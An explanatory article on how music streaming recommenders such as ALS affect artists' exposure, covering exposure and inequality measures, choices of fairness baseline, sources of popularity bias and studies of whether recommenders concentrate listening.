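# How music recommenders built to satisfy listeners affect artists

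## What do music recommenders optimise, and how is an artist's exposure measured?

A music recommender selects and ranks songs or artists for a particular listener. Streaming services such as Spotify and Apple Music use recommenders to build personalised playlists, order the home screen and search results, and keep music playing after an album ends. Four parties have a stake in the ranking. The listener pays a subscription or hears advertisements. The service runs the recommender and collects the money. The artist makes the recording and usually releases it through a rightsholder, which is either a record label or a distributor that uploads music for a fee. The service pays the rightsholder, which pays the artist under a private contract.

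Recommenders choose only some of what people hear. In *Artist Gender Representation in Music Streaming*, a 2020 study of Spotify's own data, Epps-Darling, Bouyer and Cramer counted any play of 30 seconds or more as a stream and separated programmed from organic streams. Programmed streams come from playlists or queues made by the service's editors or algorithms, while organic streams are those the listener asked for by searching or opening a personal library. Editors' and algorithms' choices are hard to separate in practice, because editors have algorithmic tools and some playlists use an algorithm to rank songs that editors picked.

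An artist's exposure is how often a music service shows or plays that artist to listeners, and how high in its lists the artist appears.

### From a play log to a ranked list

Music recommenders learn from logs of who played what. Researchers call this implicit feedback, because the system infers taste from behaviour instead of asking for ratings. *Collaborative Filtering for Implicit Feedback Datasets* (Hu, Koren and Volinsky, 2008), the standard treatment, describes a recommender for television programmes. The paper notes that such data contain no reliable dislikes, because a viewer who never watched a show may hate it or may never have heard of it. The data are also noisy, since the television may be on while the viewer sleeps. A high count is evidence that a viewer likes a show, but it does not show that they like it more than one they watched once.

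Their method is a form of collaborative filtering, which predicts what a listener will play from the plays of listeners with similar histories. It needs no information about how the music sounds. Their version is named after its fitting procedure, alternating least squares (ALS).

Take a listener who has played artist A twelve times, artist B once and artist C never. ALS splits each count into a guess about preference and a confidence in that guess. The preference is 1 for A and B and 0 for C. The confidence is 1 + αr, where r is the play count and α is a constant. Hu and colleagues found that α = 40 worked well on their television data, and with that value the confidences are 481 for A, 41 for B and 1 for C. So the system holds the belief "this listener does not want C" very weakly. ALS then looks for the numbers that make this cost as small as possible:

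cost = Σᵤᵢ cᵤᵢ (pᵤᵢ − xᵤ·yᵢ)² + λ (Σᵤ ‖xᵤ‖² + Σᵢ ‖yᵢ‖²)

- u is a listener and i an artist (or a song), and the first sum runs over every possible pair, including all the pairs with no plays.
- pᵤᵢ is the preference, 1 or 0, and cᵤᵢ is the confidence.
- xᵤ is a list of numbers describing the listener, and yᵢ is a list of the same length describing the artist. Hu and colleagues give 20 to 200 numbers as typical.
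- xᵤ·yᵢ is the predicted preference: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up.
- λ sets a penalty on large numbers, which stops the system from memorising the log.

A fitting procedure sets the entries in xᵤ and yᵢ, and nobody chooses what they mean. It starts with some values, holds the artists' lists fixed and solves exactly for the best lists for listeners, then does the reverse. Each step lowers the objective function, and about ten rounds usually suffice. Two listeners with similar histories end up with similar lists, which is how one person's plays affect another's recommendations.

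If our listener's list is (0.9, 0.2), an unplayed artist with (0.8, 0.1) scores 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74, and one with (0.1, 0.9) scores 0.9 × 0.1 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.27. The system sorts the available artists by score and shows the top ten, or as many as there are slots.

Designers train this system to minimise its objective, and every term in that objective concerns how well the numbers reproduce what listeners played. Artists appear only as something to predict, and no term depends on how many people an artist reaches or what the artist earns.

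ALS is old, but researchers still use it. *Evaluating Recommender System Algorithms for Generating Local Music Playlists* (2019) notes that it was an integral part of the system that won a 2018 competition on continuing music playlists, and *Uncertainty in Repeated Implicit Feedback as a Measure of Reliability* (2025) still treats it as a competitive benchmark. Much of the academic evidence on artists' exposure uses ALS because it is well understood and anyone can run it. The large services run more elaborate systems. Epps-Darling and colleagues, two of whom worked at Spotify, describe stacks of many models that combine collaborative filtering with traits of the music such as tempo and genre.

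### What the services say they optimise

Music services describe the aims of their recommenders but do not publish their objectives as formulas. On its page about recommendations, last updated in March 2026, Spotify says it "prioritises listener satisfaction when recommending content". The page lists the main inputs: a "taste profile" built from the listener's searches, listens, skips and saves; the listener's language, age and rough location; trends among other users; and facts about the content, such as genre and release date. Spotify adds that recommendations "shouldn't just optimise for the next click" and that commercial considerations, such as what the content costs, may influence them in some cases.

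In a newsroom interview with two of its staff, Spotify said its recommendations aim for relevance, diversity in listening, and opportunities for artists and creators to find an audience.

The service cannot observe satisfaction directly, so it has to use engagement as a proxy. Engagement is measured listening behaviour, such as plays over 30 seconds, saves, skips and returns to the service. The company's description does not specify which combination of these measures its systems maximise, how each is weighted, or whether artists' opportunities are measured and included in the calculation or are only an aim.

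### How streams become pay

Exposure matters to artists in its own right, and it also brings in money. Most large services pay pro rata, which means they pool subscription and advertising revenue and divide it by share of streams. Spotify calls this "streamshare" in its guide for artists. In the guide's example, if an artist accounts for 1% of all streams in a country, the artist's rightsholders receive 1% of the recording royalties Spotify pays there. Spotify pays out roughly two-thirds of its music revenue as royalties, about four-fifths of that for recordings and the rest for songwriting. Its total payout for 2025 was $11 billion, according to TechRadar's *‘20 years ago, this industry was fighting for survival’* (2026).

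Streams have no fixed price. In ABC News' *You use Spotify to listen to music*, Spotify's Charlie Hellman gives the example of a $10 subscription, of which $7 goes to rightsholders. If the subscriber plays only one song all month, that stream pays $7, but if they play 700, each stream pays one cent.

Streaming services can divide subscription money pro rata or use a user-centric system, which divides each subscriber's money only among the artists that subscriber played. Suppose two subscribers each put $7 into the pool, and one plays artist X 90 times while the other plays artist Y 10 times. Pro rata sends $12.60 to X's rightsholder and $1.40 to Y's, while a user-centric system sends $7 to each. Unions of independent artists have campaigned for user-centric payment, and a new service called Vocana launched with it in November 2026 (Houghton, 2026, *Indie Streamer Vocana Launches With Royalty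 Calculator*).

Under pro rata, artists are paid according to their share of everyone's listening. The pool for a given month and country does not grow with each extra play, so an extra stream for one artist slightly reduces what all the others receive. Recommended plays count towards the share just as requested plays do, except for songs enrolled in Spotify's Discovery Mode, where Spotify takes a commission in exchange for a better chance of recommendation. A recommender that moves one per cent of plays from one group of artists to another therefore moves about one per cent of the recording money too. Over longer periods the pool can grow, and Spotify argues that it does because people who stream more keep paying, which raises total payouts. A recommender may enlarge the pool while also changing how it is divided.

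Since April 2024, a track has needed at least 1,000 streams in the previous twelve months to earn any recording royalties on Spotify. Spotify puts the amount at stake at an average of $0.03 a month per track. For a track below the threshold, the lack of listeners is a much bigger problem than the lost royalties.

### Five ways to count exposure

The simplest measure is the **share of recommendations** that a group, such as women, local acts or newcomers, receives out of all the slots in all the lists.

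Ferraro, Serra and Bauer (2021), in *Break the Loop*, computed this for ALS on LFM-1b, a public set of listening logs from the music site Last.fm. They kept only solo artists whose gender the MusicBrainz database lists as female or male, a binary they acknowledge is inadequate. After dropping listeners and tracks with few plays, they had 112,291 listeners and 33,325 artists. Women made up 25.44% of the artists in the top ten recommendations.

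A group's share of recommendations doesn't show where its artists appear in the list, and people pay most attention to the top. So Ferraro and colleagues also report the **average position of the first artist from a group**, counting the top slot as 0. For ALS, the first man appeared at position 0.61 on average and the first woman at 6.77.

Chance would produce much of that gap. If 23% of artists are women and a system fills lists at random, about 3.3 men will precede the first woman on average, and about 0.3 women will precede the first man. Ferraro and colleagues found the same values for random lists (3.30 and 0.30). The difference between 3.3 and 6.77 still needs explaining. ALS may put women lower in each list, or it may give some listeners many women and others, perhaps metal fans, hardly any, which would raise the average. This measure cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

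**Rank-discounted exposure** uses every position and not just the first. Each slot gets a weight that shrinks down the list, and a group's exposure is the sum of the weights of the slots it holds. A common choice for the weight at rank r, counting from 1, is 1/log₂(r + 1). This gives 1 for the top slot, 0.63 for the second, 0.5 for the third and 0.29 for the tenth. (The same discount sits inside nDCG, a standard score for ranking accuracy.) Consider two ten-item lists, each with three women and seven men:

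| | List A | List B |
|---|---|---|
| Ranks held by women | 1, 2, 3 | 8, 9, 10 |
| Women's share of the list | 30% | 30% |
| Position of first woman, counted from 0 | 0 | 7 |
| Women's rank-discounted exposure | 2.13 | 0.91 |
| As a share of the list's total, 4.54 | 47% | 20% |

The women in list A have more than twice the exposure of the women in list B, even though women hold the same number of slots in both lists.

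The 47% and 20% figures, however, depend on the discount, which is a convention. *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems* (Rampisela, 2025), a doctoral thesis at the University of Copenhagen, catalogues the alternatives in use. One assumes that a person moves on from each item to the next with a fixed probability. With a probability of 0.8, women's share of exposure in list B falls from 20% to 11%, and with 0.5 it falls below 1%. Published work uses both values. The right discount for music depends on the setting, since a listener scanning a screen of album covers behaves differently from one who lets a queue play while cooking.

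The remaining two measures don't require dividing artists into groups. The **number of distinct artists reached** counts the artists who appear in at least one listener's list. ALS reached 15,194 artists in the Last.fm data, while recommending the most popular artists to everybody reached 336, about 1% of those available. Yet the popularity list did better for women on both of the measures above, so anyone comparing the two systems only on gender would have chosen it. Women held 32% of its slots, and the first woman came at position 0.13 on average, ahead of the first man at 1.73. A few female stars at the top of the chart were enough to produce these figures.

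Finally, the **Gini coefficient** measures how unequally the system spreads exposure over all artists. It is the average absolute difference in exposure between pairs of artists, divided by twice the mean exposure. The coefficient is 0 if all artists get the same exposure and close to 1 if one artist gets all of it. Unlike a count of distinct artists, it reflects how much exposure each artist gets.

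### What a single score hides

Rampisela's thesis is largely about how such measures mislead. Counting distinct artists treats an artist recommended once the same as one recommended a million times. The Gini coefficient has a subtler problem, because a recommender may be unable to reach its end points of 0 and 1. If 100 listeners each get ten recommendations from a catalogue of 100,000 artists, at least 99,000 artists must get none, and the most even distribution possible still has a Gini of 0.99. That figure therefore doesn't show that the recommender is grossly unfair. At the other end, the system cannot give all exposure to one artist if each list must contain ten different ones. Rampisela corrects for this by rescaling the measure so that 0 and 1 correspond to the fairest and least fair lists possible.

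Another difficulty is that exposure can be unequal in different ways. Suppose four artists share 40 units of exposure. In one distribution, one artist gets 25 units and the others get 5 each. In a second, three artists get 13 each and the fourth is nearly invisible, with 1. The Gini coefficient is 0.375 for the first distribution and 0.225 for the second, so the second is more equal by that measure. It is not obvious that an artist should prefer the second if they had to choose without knowing which place they would occupy.

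Li, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *Unpacking Provider Exposure Unfairness*, proposed in November 2026 that evaluators stop relying on one number and use a family of them, which they borrowed from welfare economics. The generalised entropy index is

GEI(α) = [1 / (Mα(α − 1))] × Σⱼ [(eⱼ/ē)^α − 1]

where M is the number of artists (Li and colleagues say "providers"), eⱼ is the exposure of artist j and ē is the mean. At α = 0 and α = 1 the formula would divide by zero and a logarithmic form replaces it; for α = 0 this is the average of ln(ē/eⱼ). The index is 0 when all artists have equal exposure. A low α gives weight to artists far below the mean and a high α gives weight to artists far above it. For the four-artist example, GEI(2) is 0.375 with the star and 0.135 with the outcast, in line with the Gini. GEI(0) reverses the order, at 0.29 with the star and 0.38 with the outcast.

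Such reversals are common in real data. Li and colleagues compared eight methods for spreading exposure on three datasets. For video-game products on Amazon, a fairness method called FOCF slightly improved the Gini coefficient, from 0.918 to 0.894, but made GEI(0) much worse, raising it from 9.47 to 13.22, probably because more brands dropped out of the lists altogether. Because the logarithm of zero is undefined, Li and colleagues add a tiny constant to every exposure. With the constant they chose, each absent brand adds about 27.6 to the sum before averaging, so GEI(0) becomes close to a count of absent brands. This also makes GEI(0) sensitive to the choice of constant. On data from the games platform Steam, changing the constant was enough to reverse which of two methods looked fairer.

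The index also splits exactly into inequality between groups and inequality within them. If two women have exposures of 19 and 1 and two men have 10 each, the group averages are identical and the between-group part is zero, although one woman has nineteen times the exposure of the other. Similarly, in one comparison of recommendation quality for listeners, Rampisela found a Gini of 0.037 between two groups of listeners and 0.446 across the individuals in them.

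This may not carry over to music. Li and colleagues used data on Amazon products, Steam games and beer reviews. They also divided each provider's exposure by the size of its catalogue, so that a firm would not look favoured merely for having many products, but royalties depend on an artist's total streams, not the average per song. And they calculated exposure from fixed lists, which, as they acknowledge, may not match what people pay attention to or what happens to a provider over time.

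### Biased compared with what?

An artist's exposure can be called high or low only relative to a baseline. Studies of music recommenders use four baselines, and disputes about whether recommenders are biased are often about which one to use.

The *catalogue* baseline asks whether a group's exposure matches its share of available artists. *Past listening* asks whether it matches what listeners were already playing. *Equal shares* asks whether groups, or individual artists, get the same amount. The *stream-maximising* baseline asks whether the system ranks each song where it should if the only aim were to get as many plays as possible, so that bias means placing a group lower than its expected plays warrant. Here is the ALS result from the Last.fm data, with women at 25.44% of recommendations, against each:

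| Baseline | Women's share it implies | Verdict on ALS |
|---|---|---|
| Catalogue | 23.3% of gender-labelled artists | Slightly generous to women |
| Past listening | 25.26% | Almost exactly neutral |
| Equal shares between women and men | 50% | Women get about half their due |
| Stream-maximising ranking | Not known from these data | Undecided |

Using the catalogue as the baseline treats every working artist alike, but it carries over whatever kept women from recording, and it ignores whether anyone wants to hear the music. A baseline of past listening reflects people's taste, and a service can defend it as giving them what they chose. But it makes any old imbalance the standard of fairness, and some of that listening was programmed for people rather than chosen by them. Some of the nine musicians interviewed by Ferraro and colleagues had in mind equal shares for women and men, one of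 them because half the world's population are women.

Giving groups equal shares of exposure also conflicts with giving individual artists equal shares. If every artist in the Last.fm data had the same exposure, women would get 23% of it, because they are 23% of the artists. For women to get half, the average woman would need 3.3 times the exposure of the average man. Some might want that to correct for barriers elsewhere in the industry, but no recommender can satisfy both forms of equality until the catalogue has as many women as men.

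Whether a list looks biased depends on both the measure and the baseline. If the Last.fm figures apply to list B, which has three women at the bottom, women's 30% share by count exceeds their share of both the catalogue and past listening. Their 20% share of rank-discounted exposure falls short of both. If those three songs are the ones this listener is least likely to play, list B's order maximises streams, and by that standard it shows no bias.

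Li and colleagues' framework can accommodate most of these positions because an evaluator can divide each artist's exposure by a target before computing the index, although the index provides no basis for choosing that target. For example, artists with exposures of 30 and 10 are unequal if their targets are the same, but equal if the target is past listening and the first artist had three times as many plays as the second.

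The stream-maximising baseline is closest to how an engineer would define an error, and economists have built tests on it that check whether songs by one group outperform others at the same rank. However, it lets small differences in expected plays produce large differences in exposure. If the system predicts that a listener will play one song with probability 0.51 and another with probability 0.50, the baseline counts ranking them in that order as correct. Under the logarithmic discount, the second song then gets 37% less exposure, although it is only 2% less likely to be played. Rampisela describes a rival principle, that exposure should be proportional to relevance, under which this ranking is unfair to the second artist. A service could satisfy that principle by alternating the two songs across listeners or days, and would lose almost no plays.

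## Why does learning from past plays favour popular artists?

A recommender has popularity bias if it recommends popular artists more than a stated baseline, usually listeners' own past listening, would warrant. The bias arises because a play log holds little evidence about little-known artists, ranking magnifies small leads, and the usual accuracy tests favour familiar songs, even though nothing in the ALS objective rewards fame. These causes operate on a single fixed log, before the system retrains on listening it has influenced.

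### Few plays mean a low score

When ALS holds the listeners' lists fixed, it finds the best list for artist i with a formula that Hu and colleagues give:

yᵢ = (XᵀCⁱX + λI)⁻¹ XᵀCⁱpⁱ

Here X holds the listeners' lists, one per row. The diagonal of Cⁱ holds the confidences for the artist, pⁱ holds the preferences, and I is the identity matrix.

The formula becomes much simpler if each list has a single number. Take N listeners who share a taste, each with the number 1, and suppose n of them have played the artist once. With α = 40 again, the confidence is 41 for a play and 1 for a missing play, so the artist's score with these listeners is

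y = 41n / (41n + (N − n) + λ)

A score of 1 would be a perfect match. The penalty λ and the N − n listeners who never played the artist both bring the score closer to 0.

The table applies this to three invented artists. Each has been played by half the people who have heard of them, so in that sense all three are equally appealing.

| Artist | Listeners with the right taste | Have heard of the artist | Have played the artist | Score with λ = 100 | Score with λ = 0 |
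|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Star of a big genre | 1,000 | 1,000 | 500 | 0.97 | 0.98 |
| Artist in a niche genre | 10 | 10 | 5 | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Obscure artist in a big genre | 1,000 | 10 | 5 | 0.16 | 0.17 |

The niche artist falls behind the star because of the penalty λ. The penalty is useful because five plays could be a fluke, but it corrects for uncertainty only by lowering scores, so an artist with few plays ends up scoring like an artist few people want. People who like only the niche genre would still get the niche artist first, because the star scores nothing with them. A listener who likes both genres equally, with 0.5 for each, would get the star first, by 0.49 to 0.33.

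Removing the penalty barely helps the obscure artist. Of the 995 listeners who did not play this artist, 990 had never heard of them. ALS counts each missing play as weak evidence of dislike, and together the missing plays outweigh the five actual plays.

Designers can reduce the handicap for niche artists by making the penalty heavier for artists with more plays. This scaling worked best in the experiments in *Revisiting the Performance of iALS on Item Recommendation Benchmarks* (2021). However, it does little for obscure artists, whose problem is a lack of plays.

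Methods other than ALS have a similar handicap built in. *Accurate and Diverse Recommendations via Propensity-Weighted Linear Autoencoders* (2025) shows this for EASE, which learns how strongly playing one item predicts playing another. EASE in effect breaks the log into patterns of items that tend to be played together and multiplies a pattern of strength σ by σ²/(σ² + λ). With λ = 100, a pattern with σ² = 10,000 keeps 99% of its weight and one with σ² = 100 keeps half. The strong patterns tend to consist of popular items.

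The length of the lists of numbers also affects how much a system favours popular artists. Ohsaka and Togashi (2023), in *Curse of "Low" Dimensionality in Recommender Systems*, point out that a system with one number per list can produce only two rankings, the order of popularity and its reverse. Each added number increases the system's capacity to represent minority tastes.

Such systems also learn popularity more strongly than any other pattern. In *How Do Recommendation Models Amplify Popularity Bias?*, Lin, Gao and colleagues (2024) broke the table of all predicted scores into components and compared the strongest one with the items' popularity. The cosine similarity, which is 1 for a perfect match, exceeded 0.98 for three models on three datasets. Models that describe each user and item with a shorter list of numbers have fewer other components to offset this one. In data from the Chinese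 review site Douban, the most popular 20% of items had 86.3% of the interactions, but a basic model with short lists gave them over 99.7% of the recommendation slots, and gave the top 0.6% of items more than 63%. In a test on film ratings, the bias was worst early in training and eased as the weaker components grew.

According to *Rethinking Popularity Bias in Collaborative Filtering via Analytical Vector Decomposition* (2025), this component arises because the fans of a popular item resemble the public at large. In the training method the paper analyses, each play pulls an item's list towards the list of the person who played it. The lists of thousands of fans average out to roughly the typical user's list, so the lists of popular items all move in the same direction, while a niche item's few fans pull its list in a direction of its own.

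### A small lead can take every slot

An artist with slightly fewer predicted plays than another ranks lower and gets less exposure, or none if the list ends between them. For example, a system might have one recommendation slot for each of 100 listeners with similar histories, and predict that each listener has a 51% chance of playing artist A and a 49% chance of playing artist B. To get the most plays, it gives all 100 slots to A, for an expected 51 plays. Splitting the slots evenly would give B 50 slots and reduce the expected total by only one play.

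Giving every slot to the artist with the higher estimate doesn't favour popular artists by itself, because B would take every slot if its estimate were higher. It harms lesser-known artists when the service also gives low scores to artists with few plays. Suppose listeners would really play B 52% of the time, but the service estimates 49% because B has few plays. B still gets no slots, and now the listeners and the service lose slightly as well.

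Longer recommendation lists help B, but in a catalogue of millions of songs, most will still fall below the cut-off. When a playlist recommender shows K songs, the song in position K + 1 gets no recommendations (Baumann and Mendler-Dünner, 2024, *Algorithmic Collective Action in Recommender Systems*). Differences in taste help more, because B would rank ahead for some of the 100 listeners if they were less alike. The bias towards popular artists should therefore be strongest where a system cannot tell listeners apart, for example because they have just joined or because the lists of numbers are too short.

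### Accuracy tests favour songs people already know

Researchers usually compare recommenders offline. They hide part of each listener's history, often a fifth, train the system on the rest and check how many of the hidden plays it predicts. The hidden plays include only songs the listener came across, and people come across popular songs more often.

Suppose two songs would each appeal to half of 100 listeners. Eighty of them have heard the first song and ten have heard the second, and everyone who liked a song they heard went on to play it. The log therefore shows that 40 people played the first song and 5 played the second. If the test hides those plays, a system that recommends the first song to everyone scores 40 hits, and one that recommends the second scores 5. But the second song would be new and welcome to 45 people, compared with 10 for the first, and the test counts all 45 of those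 recommendations as mistakes.

Designers deliberately keep popularity bias in some recommenders. The method in *Markov Random Fields for Collaborative Filtering* (2019) evens out differences in popularity during training, then restores them before making predictions. The paper describes popularity bias in the predictions as "very important for obtaining high recommendation accuracy", because the data held back for testing can be expected to share the bias of the training data.

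A service can avoid the problem by recommending unfamiliar songs in a live experiment and recording whether people play them. Outside researchers can rarely do this, so most of the public evidence on popularity bias comes from offline studies.

### What researchers found in listening data

Work on popularity bias in music recommendation goes back at least to *From hits to niches?* (Celma and Cano, 2008), which studied how easily a person could get from a famous artist to an obscure one by clicking on "similar artists". Celma's doctoral thesis, *Music Recommendation and Discovery in the Long Tail* (Celma Herrada, 2009), gives the details and compares three networks of links between artists. Last.fm's network was based mainly on collaborative filtering and covered 122,801 artists. Professional editors at All Music Guide made the second, and software made the third by comparing how 1.3 million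 tracks sounded. The thesis divides artists by total plays into a head of 82 artists, a middle and a long tail.

| Network | Links from the stars that lead to the tail | Clicks from a star to a 40% chance of being in the tail | Correlation between an artist's plays and incoming links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last.fm | 0% | 5 | 0.62 |
| All Music Guide editors | 33% | 2 | 0.48 |
| Sound similarity | 29% | 2 | 0.03 |

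Last.fm's network kept famous and obscure artists apart, which isn't quite the same as favouring the famous. Someone who kept clicking at random would eventually spend 54% of the time among obscure artists on Last.fm, compared with 43% on the editors' network and 41% on the network based on sound similarity, because obscure artists on Last.fm mostly linked to each other. The Last.fm artist with the most incoming links was the jazz trumpeter Donald Byrd, who ranked 6,362nd by plays. Sound similarity has a drawback too. Celma Herrada notes that it cannot screen out very poor music, which a popularity effect does.

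*The Unfairness of Popularity Bias in Music Recommendation* (Kowald, Schedl and Lex, 2019) tested recommendations to individual people, rather than links between artists, using data on 3,000 Last.fm listeners and 352,805 artists. A third of the listeners had the least mainstream taste in the data, a third were near the median and a third had the most mainstream taste. Six algorithms trained on 80% of the data and recommended ten artists to each person. All except random choice recommended more popular artists more often.

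On its own, that is weak evidence of bias. If people listen to popular artists more, a system that copied their taste perfectly would also recommend those artists more. So the researchers also measured what Kowald later called popularity lift:

popularity lift = (average popularity of recommended artists − average popularity of artists in listeners' histories) / average popularity of artists in listeners' histories

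An artist's popularity here is the share of all listeners who have played them, and a lift of 0 means that the recommendations match past listening in popularity. Kowald (2025), in *Investigating Popularity Bias Amplification in Recommender Systems Employed in the Entertainment Domain*, reports figures for two algorithms on a similar Last.fm sample. UserKNN, which recommends artists played by the most similar listeners, had a lift of 0.52 for the least mainstream group, 0.82 for the middle group and 0.80 for the most mainstream. For NMF, a method related to ALS that allows no negative numbers, the lifts were 0.10, 0.17 and 0.33. Both algorithms recommended more popular artists than each group had been playing, but the increase was much smaller with NMF.

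The least mainstream listeners also got the least accurate predictions from both algorithms. On a scale of play counts up to 1,000, UserKNN's average error was 54.3 for them, 46.8 for the middle group and 49.8 for the most mainstream. A recommender can therefore work well for the average listener but poorly for the listeners little-known artists depend on.

The least mainstream listeners had the lowest lift, which is odd because they had the highest in the film and anime data that Kowald also examined. Kowald attributes the difference to repeated listening. People watch most films once, but they play their favourite artists hundreds of times, and the measure counts each artist in a history only once.

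The distortion can be large. Suppose a listener plays one star 200 times and nine obscure artists once each, and that 30% of all listeners have played the star and 1% have played each of the others. The average popularity in this history is 3.9% if every artist counts once, but 28.8% if every play counts. Recommendations with an average popularity of 10% then have a lift of +1.56 by the first method, which indicates a heavy bias towards stars, and −0.65 by the second, which indicates a heavy bias against them. Kowald proposes a version weighted by plays, which would more closely reflect how artists earn money.

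### Less bias does not always cost accuracy

If popularity bias only reflected what listeners want, reducing it should make recommendations worse. *Analyzing Item Popularity Bias of Music Recommender Systems* (Lesota, Melchiorre et al., 2021) tested seven algorithms on data from 19,972 Last.fm users and about 100,000 songs. For each user, it compared the median popularity of the recommended songs with that of the songs in the user's history. It measured accuracy with nDCG on the top ten recommendations.

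| Algorithm | How it chooses songs | Change in median popularity | nDCG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most popular | Same hits for everyone | +975% | 0.045 |
| VAE | Neural network that compresses and rebuilds histories | +736% | 0.191 |
| ALS | Lists of numbers fitted to plays | +317% | 0.184 |
| SLIM | Learns which songs go together | +100% | 0.365 |
| ItemKNN | Calculates song similarity by a fixed formula | +5% | 0.301 |
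| BPR | Lists of numbers trained to rank played songs above unplayed ones | −4% | 0.129 |
| Random | Chance | −87% | 0.000 |

For the typical listener, the median song recommended by ALS was about four times as popular as the median song in their own history. More accurate algorithms were not consistently more or less biased towards popular songs. SLIM and ItemKNN were both much less biased and much more accurate than ALS, while BPR was less biased but also less accurate than ALS. SLIM was more accurate than ItemKNN but also more biased.

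More accurate recommenders are sometimes also less biased towards popular items. Of the four personalised algorithms that Kowald and colleagues tested, NMF was both the most accurate and the least biased. Ohsaka and Togashi ran ALS on the Million Song Dataset, describing each listener and song with between 64 and 4,096 numbers, and the most accurate version was also the least biased towards popular songs. The two goals conflicted slightly with film ratings, where the least biased version was not the most accurate. On film and product data, they also found pairs of models with nearly equal accuracy but very different inequality between items. A developer who looked only at accuracy could pick the more unequal model because it was smaller and cheaper to run. Makers of the overlooked items would then lose exposure with no benefit to listeners or viewers.

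These comparisons probably understate how good the less biased systems are, because offline tests don't count it as a success when a system recommends a song the listener never played but would have liked. On the other hand, Lesota and colleagues' measure counts each song in a history once, however often the person played it, so repeated listening may inflate the popularity increases in the table.

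Lesota and colleagues also found that most of the algorithms shifted recommendations further towards popular songs for female *listeners* than for male ones. With ALS, the increase in median popularity was 27 percentage points larger for women than for users as a whole, although SLIM showed the opposite pattern. They did not measure whether the systems recommended female *artists* less.

### A model from a working service

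Last.fm data have limits whichever measure researchers use. Researchers published the logs behind Kowald's studies in 2016, and streaming has changed since then. In Lesota and colleagues' sample, men did about 80% of the listening. The logs also don't separate programmed from organic streams. Baumann and Mendler-Dünner note that most large platforms have moved from collaborative filtering to neural networks that consider song order when extending a playlist.

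Baumann and Mendler-Dünner tested one of these in a study of how fans might promote a song by adding it to their playlists. They used a model that the French streaming service Deezer had released, a public version of one it used for all its listeners. The model is a transformer, a type of neural network that learns which parts of a sequence matter for predicting what comes next. The researchers trained it on about a million playlists that Spotify users in the United States made between 2010 and 2017, then used it to continue 10,000 playlists that were not in the training data.

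The Gini coefficient of recommendations was 0.87 across artists and 0.80 across songs, and 10% of artists received 80% of the recommendations. Much of this inequality was already in the playlists, where nearly half of all songs appeared only once, so a model that just copied the playlists would also have a high Gini coefficient.

The better evidence of amplification is that the model recommended common songs disproportionately often. A typical song that appeared in 2% of the training playlists was recommended for about 3.6% of the test playlists, or 1.8 times as often. Many rare songs got no recommendations. A group of 157 especially common songs averaged 361 recommendations each, while about 2.2 million others averaged 0.29.

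Moving to a newer kind of model did not remove popularity bias. The experiment can't show how much exposure artists on Deezer gain or lose, because the model learned from another service's playlists and ran without the editors and other systems that also decide what Deezer's listeners hear.

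## Do recommenders concentrate listening on real services?

Offline tests can show that an algorithm favours popular artists, but not what people would have played without it. On a working service, a recommendation replaces something else, such as a chart, an editor's playlist, an older algorithm or the listener's own search. The same recommender may concentrate listening compared with one of these and spread it out compared with another.

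The best-supported findings are that personalised recommendations spread consumption more widely than a popularity chart does, and that updates to a mature recommender can spread it further. There is weaker evidence that recommenders make people's listening more alike than it would be if they found music themselves. Only some of this evidence comes from randomised experiments, and the two largest experiments concern podcasts and video.

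### Variety for one listener and for everyone

A recommender can widen what each person plays while narrowing what the public plays overall. Suppose four listeners each play 100 songs a month, all by one favourite artist, and each has a different favourite. A service then persuades each of them to give half their plays to an artist they haven't played before.

| | Each listener's plays | Artists per listener | Artists played in total | Largest artist's share of all plays |
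|---|---|---|---|---|
| No recommendations | 100 of a favourite | 1 | 4 | 25% |
| Same star for everyone | 50 of the favourite, 50 of the star | 2 | 5 | 50% |
| A different new artist for each | 50 of the favourite, 50 of the new artist | 2 | 8 | 12.5% |

If the service recommends the same star to everyone, the star gets half of all plays, but if it recommends a different artist to each listener, no artist gets more than an eighth. Each listener ends up with two artists in both cases.

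Economists often measure concentration with the Herfindahl–Hirschman index (HHI), which is the sum of the squared shares. It is 1 if one artist gets every play and 0.25 if four artists share them equally. When N listeners all play the same number of songs,

HHI of all plays = (1/N) × A + (1 − 1/N) × B

- A is the average HHI of a single listener's plays.
- B is the average overlap between two listeners. To find the overlap, multiply their shares for each artist and add up the products.

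With the shared star, A is 0.5 and B is 0.25, which raises the total from 0.25 without recommendations to about 0.31. With a different artist for each listener, A is still 0.5 but B is 0, and the total falls to 0.125. On a service with millions of listeners, the term containing A is close to zero. Concentration then depends almost entirely on how much people's listening overlaps, so a study of how varied each person's listening is can't show how unequally plays are divided among artists.

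### Compared with no recommendations

*Blockbuster Culture's Next Rise or Fall* (Fleder and Hosanagar, 2009) uses a mathematical model to make an influential argument that recommenders concentrate consumption. In the model, people with similar taste choose one after another between two products, which could be songs A and B. Without a recommendation, each person would play A with probability p. The service recommends whichever song the group has played more so far, and each person accepts the recommendation with probability r. The next person therefore plays A with probability p(1 − r) + r if A is ahead, but only p(1 − r) if it is behind.

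With p = 0.7 and r = 0.5, those probabilities are 0.85 and 0.35, and A's share of plays eventually settles at one or the other. Fleder and Hosanagar calculate that it settles at 85% about 73% of the time, so the recommender usually turns a 70–30 split into an 85–15 split. The rest of the time, A falls to 35% and the song that fewer people wanted takes the lead with 65%. On average, whichever song leads ends up with about 80% of plays, up from 70% without the recommender.

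The split can become more equal if both the group's preference and the recommender's influence are mild. With p = 0.6 and r = 0.25, A ends at either 70% or 45%, and 45–55 is closer to equal than the original 60–40. For most values of p and r, though, expected concentration rises.

In the model, a recommender cannot help an unknown song, because everyone already knows both songs and the whole group gets the same recommendation. Fleder and Hosanagar therefore also simulated 50 consumers choosing among 50 products. Each consumer was unaware of many of the products, and the recommenders made them aware of new ones. Some common types of collaborative filtering still reduced the diversity of total sales, even though individuals could end up buying a wider range. Giving popular products less weight when choosing what to recommend, as many firms do, did not always increase diversity.

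In *Will the Global Village Fracture Into Tribes?*, Hosanagar, Fleder and colleagues (2014) studied users of a free add-on to Apple's iTunes player that suggested songs by artists similar to the one playing. They compared 858 people who installed it in March 2007 with 858 similar people who installed it in May or later. The add-on uploaded each person's iTunes history, so the researchers could see which songs both groups had added to their libraries in January–February and in March–April.

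The researchers scored each pair of people from 0, for no artists in common, to 1, for the same artists in the same proportions. Average similarity rose from 0.0097 to 0.0158 among people with the add-on, and from 0.0081 to 0.0090 in the other group. Some of the increase came from people with the add-on acquiring more music, which creates more chances to overlap, but they also chose a more similar mix of artists.

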